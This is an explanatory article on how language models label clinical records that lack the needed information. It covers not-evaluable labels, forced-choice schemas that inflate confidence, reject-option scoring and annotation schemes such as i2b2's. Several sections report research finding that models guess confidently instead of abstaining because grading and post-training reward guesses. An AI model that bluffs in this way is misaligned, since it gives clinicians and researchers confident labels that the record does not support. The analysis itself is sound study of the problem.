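# Missing information and the not-evaluable option when language models classify clinical records

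## Missing information in clinical records and the labels used for it

Clinicians write much of what they learn about a patient as free text, in admission notes, discharge summaries and radiology reports. A researcher studying a thousand patients needs that information in a table, with columns for findings such as fever and chest pain. Traditionally, people fill in the table by reading every note. Hospitals and research groups now use large language models for some of this reading. These are programs trained on huge amounts of text that produce text in reply to an instruction.

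In a classification task, the model receives a record, a question and a list of permitted labels, and returns one of the labels. *Comparison of local large language models for extraction of signs and symptoms* (Spiero, Rijk and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample instruction that asks the model to classify whether the patient has fever or not, which allows only two labels. The human annotators whose work the study used had three labels for each symptom: "present", "absent" and "not reported". They could use "not reported" for a note that does not mention fever or temperature, but the sample instruction has no equivalent label.

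The software around the model can enforce the list strictly. In *Automated RECIST tumor response classification through prompt-guided large language models* (2026), Mergen, Busch and colleagues told Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, to answer only with one of five abbreviations for the state of a tumour. In the simplest version of their set-up, a program kept only the first abbreviation it found in the reply, so it would have discarded any remark that the report lacked a measurement.

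A *not-evaluable label* is a permitted label for records that lack the information needed to assign any of the others. It may be worded as "not documented", "unknown" or "unable to determine". The other permitted labels are *substantive labels*. A *forced label* is one that a model picks from a list with no not-evaluable option.

### Why a fact is missing

Here is an invented note from an emergency department:

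> Man, 58. Chest pressure since 06:00, came on carrying boxes upstairs. Sweaty. Not short of breath. Hypertension; other history in GP letter. ECG NAD. Bloods to follow. Triage: pain since last night. Aspirin given, admit cardiology.

Suppose a study of heart attacks needs to know whether this man has a family history of heart disease, whether his troponin (a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle) was raised, whether he smokes, and whether his calves were swollen. All four facts are missing from the note, each for a different reason. Nobody asked about his family history, and nobody has tested his troponin yet. His smoking history is in the general practitioner's letter, which the model does not receive. The doctor looked at his calves, found them normal and thought the finding too irrelevant to write down.

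Health data standards have codes for most of these reasons. HL7, which publishes widely used standards for exchanging medical data, lists fifteen in *DataAbsentReason* (2019). They include "not asked", "asked but unknown", "asked but declined", "not performed" for a test nobody did, "temporarily unknown" for a value likely to arrive later, and "as text" for a value that is in the narrative instead of its own field. The list has no code for a normal finding that the doctor chose not to record, as with the calves. A clinician or computer system also has to supply the codes at the time. The finished note given to a model has four blanks, with a hint about the GP letter and another about the blood tests.

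Omissions of that last kind are common, and they are not random. Kostopoulou, Tracey and Delaney (2021), in *Can decision support combat incompleteness and bias in routine primary care data?*, examined what British GPs wrote after seeing actors who played patients. The scripts contained 34 to 56 items of information. Using their usual record system, the GPs recorded about 12 items per visit, and on average 71% of those related to the diagnosis they had given. So a symptom that suggested a different illness was less likely to be recorded.

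For many questions, most clinical records contain no answer. Of the 2,000 Dutch GP notes on chest infections that Spiero and colleagues used, 85.3% did not mention chest pain and 96.9% did not mention confusion. Mesbah, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Variability in documentation of neurological and psychiatric examinations among emergency department patients*, found that reflexes were recorded in 1.4% of emergency visits for psychiatric complaints. They caution that incomplete documentation does not in itself mean incomplete care.

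### Five states of the evidence

For any one question, the evidence in a record can be in one of five states. The invented note has an example of each.

| State | Question | Evidence in the note | Fitting label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented presence | Was he sweating? | "Sweaty" | Yes |
| Documented absence | Was he short of breath? | "Not short of breath" | No |
| Silence | Does he smoke? | Nothing | Not evaluable |
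| Conflicting evidence | Did the pain start today? | "Since 06:00" and "since last night" | Whatever a written rule dictates; without a rule, not evaluable |
| Question does not apply | Was his last menstrual period over six weeks ago? | "Man" | Not applicable |

People frequently merge these states, often without noticing. The most consequential merger treats silence as documented absence, so a patient whose record doesn't mention smoking becomes a "non-smoker". Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, defines the two separately: "yes" when the note affirms the feature, "no" when it contains an explicit negation, and "not_documented" when it has neither. Murin adds that "not_documented" is not a midpoint between yes and no. It describes the available evidence, so averaging it in as a half would be a mistake. Not all annotators follow this policy, and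 some projects deliberately treat silence as "no".

An instruction can also erase the difference before any label is assigned. *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models* uses a prompt that asks the model to list the patient's presenting symptoms and leave out anything the patient denies. This gives a clean list of symptoms, but when cough is missing from it, a reader can't tell whether the patient denied having a cough or the doctor never asked about one.

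Conflicting evidence is a different problem from missing information because the record supports more than one answer. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026), which concerns the forms that hospitals fill in for disease registries, describes how a patient's arrival time may differ between the triage note, the ambulance handover and the nursing intake. Discharge times can also differ between the physician's note, the nurse's note and the billing record. A registry can settle most such conflicts with a rule, for instance that the triage time counts, and the record then determines a label.

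When a question does not apply to a patient, it has no answer, so nothing is missing from the record and more information would not help. HL7 uses the example of a last menstrual period for a male patient. The transplant registry CIBMTR keeps this state separate in its manual. For tumours outside the main set chosen for measurement, the page *recist criteria* uses "not evaluable" when nobody did the imaging or only some lesions were measured, and "not applicable" when the patient has no such tumours. If a list offers only "not evaluable", both kinds of patient will get that label, and anyone who later counts the gaps in the records will count too many.

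All five states describe the record, which may not match the patient's condition. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) had observers follow emergency physicians in training and compare their actions with their notes. The observations corroborated 53.2% of the body systems that the notes listed as examined and 38.5% of the groups of symptoms listed as asked about. A note that a finding is absent is therefore better evidence than no mention of it, but it doesn't prove that anyone checked.

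### A gap in the record and an unsure model

A model's output may be uncertain both on whether the man with chest pressure had a raised troponin and on whether his ECG, the tracing of the heart's electrical activity, was abnormal. Even an expert cardiologist could not answer the first question from this note alone. The note does answer the second, with "ECG NAD", which British doctors use to mean "nothing abnormal detected". But NAD can also stand for "no acute distress", and a model may split its probability between the two readings.

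Only the troponin question warrants a not-evaluable label. A question warrants that label when even a perfect reader of the same record could not answer it, because the record lacks the information. If a perfect reader could answer, the difficulty lies with the model, and the useful output is its best substantive label with a low *confidence*, a number between 0 and 1 that a person can use to decide which labels to check. A stronger model or a glossary of abbreviations may resolve the ECG question, but answering the troponin question requires a blood test.

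In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) has the model return a status (present, absent or unknown) and a separate confidence for every fact. "Unknown, 0.95" means the model is nearly certain that the note lacks the fact. "Absent, 0.55" means the note seems to contain a denial, but the model had trouble reading it. A single "unsure" label would make these two cases look alike.

A model may also be uncertain because it lacks medical knowledge, regardless of what the record contains. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) asks models whether a patient meets a clinical criterion, with the labels "Met", "Not met" and "Unable to determine". It tests each model only on scoring systems that the model has already explained correctly, so a wrong answer about an incomplete case is unlikely to come from not knowing the rules. However, one of its prompts encourages the model to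 choose "Unable to determine" when uncertain, which covers both missing information and gaps in the model's medical knowledge. The prompt would be more precise if it mentioned the information in the record.

Some cases involve both a gap in the record and a loosely defined question. *An ambiguity taxonomy* includes a frailty scale that some kinds of note capture better than others and that human abstractors score inconsistently. A perfect reader would first want to know what the registry means by frail.

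### Labels medicine already has

Medicine had official versions of the not-evaluable label long before anyone gave clinical records to a language model. Two of them come from fields where a wrong guess can have serious consequences.

Drug-safety experts use the WHO-UMC scale, named after the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, to judge whether a medicine caused a patient's reaction. *The West Africa Lassa fever Consortium pre-positioned protocol*, a plan for a trial of Lassa fever treatments, sets out its six categories. Four form a ladder: certain, probable, possible and unlikely. The other two are for reports that the experts cannot yet place, or cannot place at all:

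- **Unassessable/unclassifiable.** The report suggests an adverse reaction, but it "cannot be judged because information is insufficient or contradictory", and nobody can supplement or verify the data.
- **Conditional/unclassified.** Something happened, a proper assessment needs more data, and the additional data are under examination.

The labels "unassessable" and "conditional" differ in whether the missing information can still be obtained. A report of a rash with no dates, from a sender whom nobody can trace, is unassessable, but the same report would be conditional if a laboratory result were on its way. "Unassessable" covers contradictory information as well as missing information, so it combines two of the five states by design.

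A report does not qualify as "possible" just because it contains little information. The definition requires a reasonable time relationship between taking the drug and the event, so a report with no dates is excluded. Information about what happened when the patient stopped the drug may be missing. Kim (2026), in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, gives language models all six categories but treats the last two as outside the ordered scale and excludes them from the agreement statistic that depends on category order.

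Cancer trials use the RECIST criteria to judge from scans whether a tumour is responding to treatment. Under version 1.1 (Eisenhauer, Therasse and colleagues, 2009, *New response evaluation criteria in solid tumours*), radiologists choose up to five "target" lesions at the start and add up their diameters. Complete response means all of them have disappeared. Partial response means the sum has fallen by at least 30% from the start. Progressive disease means the sum has risen by at least 20%, and at least 5 mm, from its smallest value so far, or a new lesion has appeared. Stable disease is anything in between.

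The patient is *not evaluable* (NE) at a given time point when nobody did any imaging or measurement. If the radiologist measured only some of the lesions, the patient is usually NE too, unless there is "a convincing argument" that the missing lesions would not change the result. In the guideline's example, three lesions add up to 50 mm at the start, but at follow-up the radiologist measures only two, which add up to 80 mm. The third lesion can only add to the total, so the disease has progressed whatever that lesion's size. A case like this, where every possible value of the missing fact leads to the same label, is a *determinable case*, and labeling it not evaluable would be wrong.

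Because one new lesion is enough for progression, a partial scan can show that a patient got worse far more easily than it can show that a patient improved. Under the guideline, if all the target lesions have vanished but nobody assessed the remaining ones, and no new lesions have appeared, the result is a partial response rather than a complete response or NE. Schwartz, Litière and colleagues (2016) later clarified in *RECIST 1.1* that in most trials a patient's response is not evaluable if doctors removed or irradiated a target lesion before the disease progressed. How a trial counts its NE patients is a separate decision that can change the reported response rate.

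Mergen and colleagues allowed their model five abbreviations: the four response categories and "baseline", for a first scan. They did not include NE. Their reports all contained the earlier measurements needed for comparison, so omitting NE may have had little effect there. If the same prompt were applied to a report from an incomplete scan, it would still force the model to choose one of the five labels.

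### Measures

To score a model, researchers compare its labels with *reference labels*, which human annotators usually assign under a written policy. The table below uses an example of 100 invented notes, each labeled for whether the patient had a fever. Each row is a reference label, and each column is a label the model gave.

| Reference label | Model: present | Model: absent | Model: not evaluable | Total |
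|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 27 | 0 | 3 | 30 |
| Absent | 0 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not evaluable | 5 | 15 | 30 | 50 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all notes where the two labels match, which here is 27 + 16 + 30, or 73%. *Recall* for a label is the share of notes correctly given that label, among those that should have it. Recall is 27 of 30, or 90%, for "present" but only 30 of 50, or 60%, for "not evaluable", a weakness that the overall accuracy does not show.

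*Precision* is the share of the model's uses of a label that are correct. The model labelled 31 notes "absent" and was right about 16 of them, so its precision for that label is 52%. The *F1 score* for a label combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high. *Macro-F1* is the average of the F1 scores of all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Here the three F1 scores are 0.87, 0.63 and 0.69, and macro-F1 is 0.73. A model that answered "not evaluable" for every note would be 50% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be 0.22.

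*Coverage* is the share of records that receive a substantive label, whether right or wrong. In the example, it is 63%. A model can easily get high coverage by guessing.

Watanabe and colleagues use both of the remaining measures, which count the errors specific to missing information. A *premature judgment* is a substantive label given to a record that lacks the information to determine one. The model made 20 of these among the 50 notes that lacked the answer (40%). An *unnecessary abstention* is a not-evaluable label given to a record that does determine an answer. The model made 7 of these among the other 50 notes (14%).

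Published figures for these measures do not always use the same denominator. Vera Zúñiga reports premature answers as a share of all cases, which would turn the 40% above into 20%. Definitions of accuracy also vary. The fever example counts a correct "not evaluable" as a success, but Vera Zúñiga compares each answer with the patient's true category, which is known from the simulation, and so counts every abstention as an error.

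## Why a closed list of labels produces confident errors

The note about the man with chest pressure does not mention smoking. If a study permits only "yes" and "no", no model can give the correct label, because the note supports neither answer, even though one of them will match the man's habits.

Developers often enforce such a list with a *schema*, a machine-readable description of the fields an output must contain and the values each field may take. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide for developers, describes a feature that makes the model's output fit the schema, except when the model refuses or its reply breaks off early. The model cannot return a third value, and because the feature requires every field, it cannot leave the field blank either. The guide warns that a model will always try to fit the schema, which can lead to *hallucinations* (plausible but false statements) when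 the input is unrelated to the schema. A developer can prevent this by permitting "null", an empty value, or by telling the model what to return when the input doesn't fit.

Adding an explanation field does not solve the problem. The model generates the fields in the order the schema lists them, so a developer can put the explanation before the label. But even if the model writes that the note does not mention smoking, the next field still has to be "yes" or "no". Anyone who loads only the labels into a table loses the explanation.

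A consistency check may also miss the problem. Murin ran three differently worded prompts on the same hospital discharge summaries, then merged the labels "no" and "not_documented" in the outputs, which removed most of the disagreement between the prompts. Murin did not rerun the models with only two labels, so the result does not show how they would behave under a forced choice. But a study that offers only two labels from the start cannot detect disagreement between "no" and "not_documented".

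### How removing a label inflates the others

A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To enforce a schema, the software sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero. It then divides each remaining probability by their total, so that they add up to 1 again. This step is called *renormalisation*, and *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives the formula:

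new probability = old probability ÷ sum of the old probabilities of all permitted tokens

Suppose that, with all three labels available, a model gives these probabilities for a silent record:

| Label | Three labels permitted | "Not evaluable" removed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.10 | 0.10 ÷ 0.30 = 0.33 |
| No | 0.20 | 0.20 ÷ 0.30 = 0.67 |
| Not evaluable | 0.70 | – |

The record is the same, but the confidence in "no" has more than tripled. The effect grows as the evidence decreases. If a model assigns 0.01 to "yes", 0.09 to "no" and 0.90 to "not evaluable", removing "not evaluable" raises its confidence in "no" to 0.90.

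Renormalisation also discards information. A record with probabilities of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 produces the same final pair, 0.33 and 0.67, as the record in the table, although the model gave most of the probability to a real answer for the first record and to there being no answer for the one in the table. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) uses the term "feasible mass" for the total probability of the permitted tokens before renormalisation, which is 0.90 for the first record and 0.30 for the one in the table. The smaller this total, the more the constraint changes the probabilities.

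The original 0.20 was the model's probability that "no" is the right label for this record. The 0.67 is that probability on the assumption that the record contains an answer, which it probably doesn't. Neither is the probability that the man is a non-smoker. If the original probabilities were well calibrated, and a researcher scored such labels against reference labels that include "not evaluable", about 20% of the "no" labels would be correct, but their stated confidence would be 67%.

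The calculation is idealised because it assumes that "no" stays exactly twice as likely as "yes" when the third label is removed. *AdapTrack* (2025) states the goal that constraining a model's output should not change the ratios between permitted outputs, and shows that real systems can fall far short of it. One reason is that listing two labels instead of three changes the prompt, so the model may weigh "yes" against "no" differently.

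Labels that are several tokens long are distorted further, because the software renormalises one token at a time without looking ahead. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives an example with three-digit binary strings that must contain exactly one 1, so the permitted strings are 001, 010 and 100. The model assigns these equal probability, so each should come out a third of the time. But the first digit can be either 0 or 1, so the software leaves the probability of each at one half, even though two permitted strings start with 0 and only one starts with 1. As a result, 100 comes out half the time and the other two strings a quarter of the time each.

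The ratios may also be unreliable when the model would otherwise have written something other than a permitted label. If its unconstrained reply would begin "The note does not mention", the permitted tokens may have almost no probability, and the label then depends on the ratio between two very small probabilities. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* gives a toy example in which the total probability of the permitted tokens was near zero early in the output.

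All of this applies to confidence computed from token probabilities. When a model writes "confidence: 0.9" beside its label, it generates that number as text. Removing a label from the list does not inflate the number by any fixed formula, so high stated confidence needs another explanation.

### What the model falls back on

When the note contains nothing about smoking, the model still has the rest of the note and whatever it learned about similar patients. *Pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts a model to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. Where the text gives no clue, the best prediction is whatever usually appears in texts like it. For this man, that could mean the *base rate*, the share of similar patients who smoke. It could also mean the typical case, the heart attack patient of the textbooks, who very often does. These can point in opposite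 directions, and it is hard to know in advance which will win. (This account is an inference from how pretraining works. It is not a measurement of what models do with silent records.)

The fallback also seems to differ between models. For *CareTransition-Audit* (2026), a clinician answered 46 questions about each of 50 discharge summaries, such as whether the summary documents the patient's social history, and chose "Unclear" 38 times. On those 38 items, Gemini answered "yes" 20 times and "Unclear" once, while Sonnet answered "no" 20 times and "Unclear" twice, although "Unclear" was on the list for both. These summaries were ambiguous and didn't necessarily omit the information, but the results show how much an answer can depend on the choice of model when the text doesn't settle it.

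However, a forced guess isn't necessarily overconfident. Suppose that 20% of the patients whose notes don't mention smoking are smokers. If a model labeled all of these patients "no" with a confidence of 0.80, it would be right about 80% of them, so its calibration would be perfect. But it would mislabel every smoker in the group, and it would base none of its labels on anything in the notes.

To do this, the model needs the base rate among patients whose notes omit the fact in question. That rate can differ a lot from the rate among all patients, because clinicians do not omit facts at random, as Kostopoulou and colleagues found with British GPs. A model with the wrong base rate will be miscalibrated, but its confidence could be too low as easily as too high.

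Some evidence suggests that a model choosing from a closed list can still be well calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints two charts of GPT-4 answering multiple-choice questions, where the only plausible responses were A, B, C and D. The model's confidence matched its accuracy well after pretraining, but less well after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for preferred outputs. The options were the same both times, so the closed list alone cannot explain the difference. Exam questions have answers, so they are an imperfect stand-in for records with missing information, but the comparison suggests that overconfidence may come from the later training.

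### When a guess pays

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and takes away L points for a wrong answer. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better only when its expected score is above 0, which means p must be greater than L/(1 + L).

| Penalty L | Answer only if p exceeds |
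|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.90 |

With no penalty, any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. With a penalty of 3, the model should be more than 75% sure. (Kalai and colleagues' 2025 text pairs the 0.75 threshold with a penalty of 2, but their own formula gives 3.)

The rule goes back to C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which concerned pattern-recognition systems that could decline to classify an input. Chow used penalties instead of points. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarises the model, wrong classifications and rejections have separate penalties, and the best strategy is to reject whenever the expected penalty for classifying is higher than the penalty for rejecting. The points version gives the same rule. Compared with a right answer, abstaining loses 1 point and a wrong answer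 loses 1 + L, so the system should abstain when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1/(1 + L), which is a quarter when L is 3.

Chow's rule depends on correct probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. Renormalisation introduces such an error. Suppose the silent record from the earlier table is scored against reference labels that include "not evaluable", with a penalty of 1 and therefore a threshold of 0.50. The renormalised confidence of 0.67 makes answering "no" look worthwhile, but at the original 0.20 the expected score is 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60, so the model should abstain.

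### Training and grading that reward guesses

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, use this rule to explain why models still make things up despite much effort to stop them. Their argument has two parts.

Pretraining produces the errors. To generate only valid statements, a model must in effect be able to tell them from invalid ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that when many wrong answers are possible, a well-calibrated model generates errors at a rate at least roughly twice its rate of mistakes in telling valid statements from random errors. Facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, are hard to classify and so hard to generate correctly. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

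One of their examples closely resembles a record that lacks the needed information. A trigram model, an old type of language model, predicts each word from only the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Its input is "out of" in both cases, so it must be wrong at least half the time. The pronoun it needs is missing from its input, just as the GP's letter is missing for a model that receives only the emergency note.

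This first part explains wrong answers but not overconfidence, because pretraining tends to leave a model well calibrated. The second part concerns *post-training*, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, and the tests developers use to judge the result. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", as in the L = 0 row of the table. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. They compare models to students who bluff in an exam because a blank answer earns nothing.

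Accuracy scores can encourage guessing even when developers don't train directly on the benchmark. In an updated version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers use scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms throughout development. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors, so a developer choosing between them on accuracy would pick o4-mini even though it guesses more.

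They also tested a simple safeguard on four frontier models. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four, but it also reduced accuracy, from 0.71 to 0.61 in Gemini 3 Pro. When the prompt instead stated a scoring scheme equivalent to a penalty of 1, the same safeguard raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55. So accuracy-based grading discourages developers from adopting a method that reduces errors. The experiment does not address whether such grading caused the models' overconfidence.

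### Objections and later tests

A model may give a false answer because it cannot retrieve the fact or because training rewarded it for not abstaining. Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them experimentally, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) focuses on that gap. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points to training on human feedback as a rival explanation, since human raters prefer responses that agree with them. That pressure would exist even if every benchmark gave credit for abstaining.

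Better incentives may not help much. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), the information needed to separate right answers from wrong ones is often missing even from a model's internal states. If so, a model cannot abstain on the right questions however the grader scores it. This seems less worrying for records that omit the answer than for trivia, because a model can find out whether a note mentions smoking by reading the note, whereas it has to judge its own memory to know whether it remembers a stranger's birthday correctly. Long records and indirect clues can still make a missing answer harder to recognize.

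*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models answer less often when the prompt states a penalty for wrong answers, as they should if they had learned to weigh risks. The penalties went up to 100 points, and the three sets of questions ranged from school mathematics to very hard expert problems. The models almost never abstained, even when the penalty made abstaining clearly the better choice. Telling them to use their own confidence to decide made almost no difference.

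Wang and colleagues then applied the L/(1 + L) rule themselves to each model's stated confidence. On the hardest questions, at penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models in their main results. GPT-5-nano's normalised score rose from −0.688 to −0.004. The stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the models were not using. Yet every score was still below zero, the score a model would get by always abstaining. This is probably because the stated confidence was too high, which Chow's rule cannot correct.

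Other results are more encouraging. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring scheme in the prompt, their four models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero without the safeguard. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were told to abstain below a given confidence. With the first prompt, Google's Gemma 3 27B abstained on under 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%. The experimenters then tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt at a threshold of 100%, and 13 produced abstention rates above 80%. The wording of the prompt may therefore explain some of the apparent failure to abstain. The two studies that scored models under stated penalties used different models and questions, so they do not contradict each other outright, and in both, models answered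 more often than they should have.

For clinical records, a penalty for wrong answers is not enough. Suppose that 5% of patients whose notes don't mention chest pain actually had it. If the grader checks answers against the patients' true condition, "no" is right 95% of the time. That is above the 0.90 threshold for a penalty of 9, so a perfectly calibrated, risk-aware model would still answer "no" for every record that doesn't mention chest pain. If the question is what the record supports, the reference labels have to include "not evaluable", and choosing it for these records should earn the full point, not the 0 that an abstention earns. Vera Zúñiga notes that some tests of clinical calculations instead fill in missing inputs with normal values, which gives a model credit for treating missing information as a normal finding.

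## Documented absence versus silence in the record

Before annotators can mark any record "not evaluable", someone has to decide what it means when a record doesn't mention something. The note about the man with chest pressure, for example, does not mention smoking. Under a *closed reading*, silence means "no", so he counts as a non-smoker. People read bus timetables this way, assuming that no bus runs at 3 a.m. if none is listed. Under an *open reading*, silence means the answer is unknown, and "no" requires a documented absence such as "never smoked".

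Some clinical risk scores use the closed reading, counting a missing value as normal, while Murin's "not_documented" label follows the open one. Neither reading suits every fact. If a discharge summary doesn't mention a kidney transplant, the patient almost certainly never had one, but leaving out nausea is much weaker evidence that the patient didn't have it.

### What a missing mention is worth

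The difference depends on how often clinicians record a fact when it is true and how often they record its absence when it is false. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 patients.

| | Kidney transplant | Nausea |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who have it | 20 | 300 |
| Of these, notes that mention it | 19 | 200 |
| Patients who don't have it | 980 | 700 |
| Of these, notes that deny it | 0 | 350 |
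| Silent notes | 981 | 450 |
| Silent notes of patients who have it | 1 (0.1%) | 100 (22%) |

A closed reading would mislabel one silent note in 981 for transplants, but more than one in five for nausea. In general, let p be the share of patients with the fact, m the share of those patients whose notes mention it, and n the share of the other patients whose notes deny it. The share of silent notes that belong to patients with the fact is then

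p(1 − m) ÷ [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)(1 − n)]

When doctors record the absence of a symptom more often, a note that doesn't mention the symptom is more likely to belong to a patient who has it. If doctors had written "no nausea" for 600 of the 700 patients without it, only 200 notes would not mention nausea, and half of those would belong to patients who had it.

Accuracy can also be misleading when the condition is rare. If 5 patients in 1,000 have a condition and their notes never mention it, the closed reading is right 99.5% of the time but misses every case. High accuracy is therefore a poor argument for a closed reading, and a high m is a much better one.

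Researchers can estimate m when a second source shows the true value. They can do this for obesity because a patient's height and weight establish it. In *Relationship between Body Mass Index and Diagnosis of Overweight or Obesity*, only 25% of 1.34 million obese US veterans had a diagnosis code for obesity, so reading a missing code as "not obese" would have misclassified the other 75%.

How much can be inferred from silence also depends on who wrote the record. *Multi-Institutional Sharing of Electronic Health Record Data to Assess Childhood Obesity* found an obesity diagnosis at any visit for only 20% of children whose body mass index had been above the 95th percentile. The rate exceeded 30% only in endocrinology and weight management clinics. Both studies counted formal diagnoses. Doctors may describe a patient's weight in free text without adding a diagnosis, so m could be higher for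 notes.

### Asking whether a clinician would have written it down

*SATIR* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies the closed reading selectively. Its system searches for clinical trials that a patient could join, and it assumes that the patient's record will contain every *salient* fact, meaning one important enough that the writer would include it. For each condition that a trial sets, a language model judges whether the record's silence counts against the condition, counts in its favour or leaves it open. The system stores these judgments, so a clinician can inspect them.

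Under the instruction for this step, a fact qualifies only if a short description of the patient would almost certainly include it. Facts that are routine, vague or easily omitted do not qualify.

A similar rule applies to records that give a fact in too little detail. A patient whose record says only "appendicitis" can match a trial for acute appendicitis, because doctors often leave out "acute", but does not match a trial for ruptured suppurative appendicitis, because a doctor would be very unlikely to leave out a rupture.

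The system as a whole found an average of 3.25 suitable trials for each patient's main complaint, compared with 2.17 for TrialGPT, the earlier system that Jin, Wang and colleagues describe in *Matching Patients to Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2023). The two systems differ in many ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the salience rule.

Even with a cautious instruction, a language model can misjudge what doctors write down. Zhou and colleagues examined trials that TrialGPT had found but their own system had missed. One trial required nausea, which the system had classed as salient. The patient had a head injury and was vomiting, but the text never used the word "nausea". In another case, the system had classed a normal ECG as salient, although doctors tend to leave out normal results. A third trial required "widespread metastatic malignant neoplastic disease",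 a phrase that hardly any patient note would contain.

The patients in this test were synthetic, and their descriptions averaged 89 words, according to Jin and colleagues. Someone writing such a summary tries to include everything important. A real record has many authors with different purposes, so the salience assumption may work less well there.

The consequences of an error also matter. In a trial search, "unknown" keeps the trial on the list for someone to check, whereas a wrong "no" can remove it without anyone noticing. This favours treating silence as "unknown" whenever it is unclear whether a fact is salient enough that the record would have mentioned it.

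### Labels for the text and labels for the patient

Competitions in medical language processing dealt with silence in the record long before large language models. i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside), a US research centre, ran several of them. Its 2006 smoking task had an "Unknown" label, according to *Heart disease risk factors detection from electronic health records using advanced NLP*.

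The 2008 task covered obesity and 15 related diseases in i2b2's collection of 1,237 discharge summaries. Two obesity experts from Massachusetts General Hospital judged each disease in each summary in two ways:

- **Textual judgments** rested strictly on the text. The labels were "present", "absent", "questionable" and "unmentioned". When the experts disagreed, a third doctor also gave a judgment and the majority decided.
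- **Intuitive judgments** also used information that the text only implied. The labels were "present", "absent" and "questionable". The organisers dropped "unmentioned" as irrelevant to this kind of judgment.

If a summary lists insulin and high blood sugar but never names diabetes, its textual label for diabetes could be "unmentioned" and its intuitive label "present". If the same summary contains no trace of gout, the textual label for gout is "unmentioned", but the intuitive label will probably be "absent" because no better one is available. As a textual label, "absent" thus means that the summary states that the patient doesn't have the disease, while as an intuitive label it means that an expert thinks the patient doesn't have it. Training or scoring a model on textual labels is therefore a different task from training or scoring it on intuitive ones.

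The label "Questionable" was for diseases that the patient might have, according to the text. It separated diseases that a doctor suspected in writing from diseases that the text didn't mention, which a single "unknown" label would not do.

To measure how well the two experts agreed, i2b2 used *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

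Suppose two annotators each label 90 of 100 notes "unmentioned" and 10 "absent". If they assigned those labels at random, they would agree on about 82 notes (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If they agree on 94, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.67. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if nearly every case gets the same label. Two clinicians checked 27 decisions by the automated judge that Zhou and colleagues used, and reached the same verdict on 24. Both accepted almost every decision, so they would be expected to agree 83% of the time by chance, and their kappa works out at only about 0.34. Zhou and colleagues reported a different statistic for this reason.

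The i2b2 experts had a higher kappa on the textual judgments than on the intuitive ones for 13 of the 16 diseases. Kappa was 0.89 for textual and 0.59 for intuitive judgments of acid reflux, and 0.79 and 0.44 for venous insufficiency (poor blood flow in the leg veins). The comparison is rough because the two sets of labels differ, but the experts seem to have found it easier to agree on what the text said than on what the patient had. The published intuitive labels do not reflect this difficulty, because the organisers had nobody to settle the disagreements and released only the cases on which both experts agreed.

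*Clinical text classification with rule-based features and knowledge-guided convolutional neural networks* reports that the textual data contained only a few "absent" and "questionable" examples, and that the training data for depression contained none of either. For diseases so rarely documented as absent, a closed reading, which treats unmentioned diseases as absent, would infer absence almost entirely from silence in the record.

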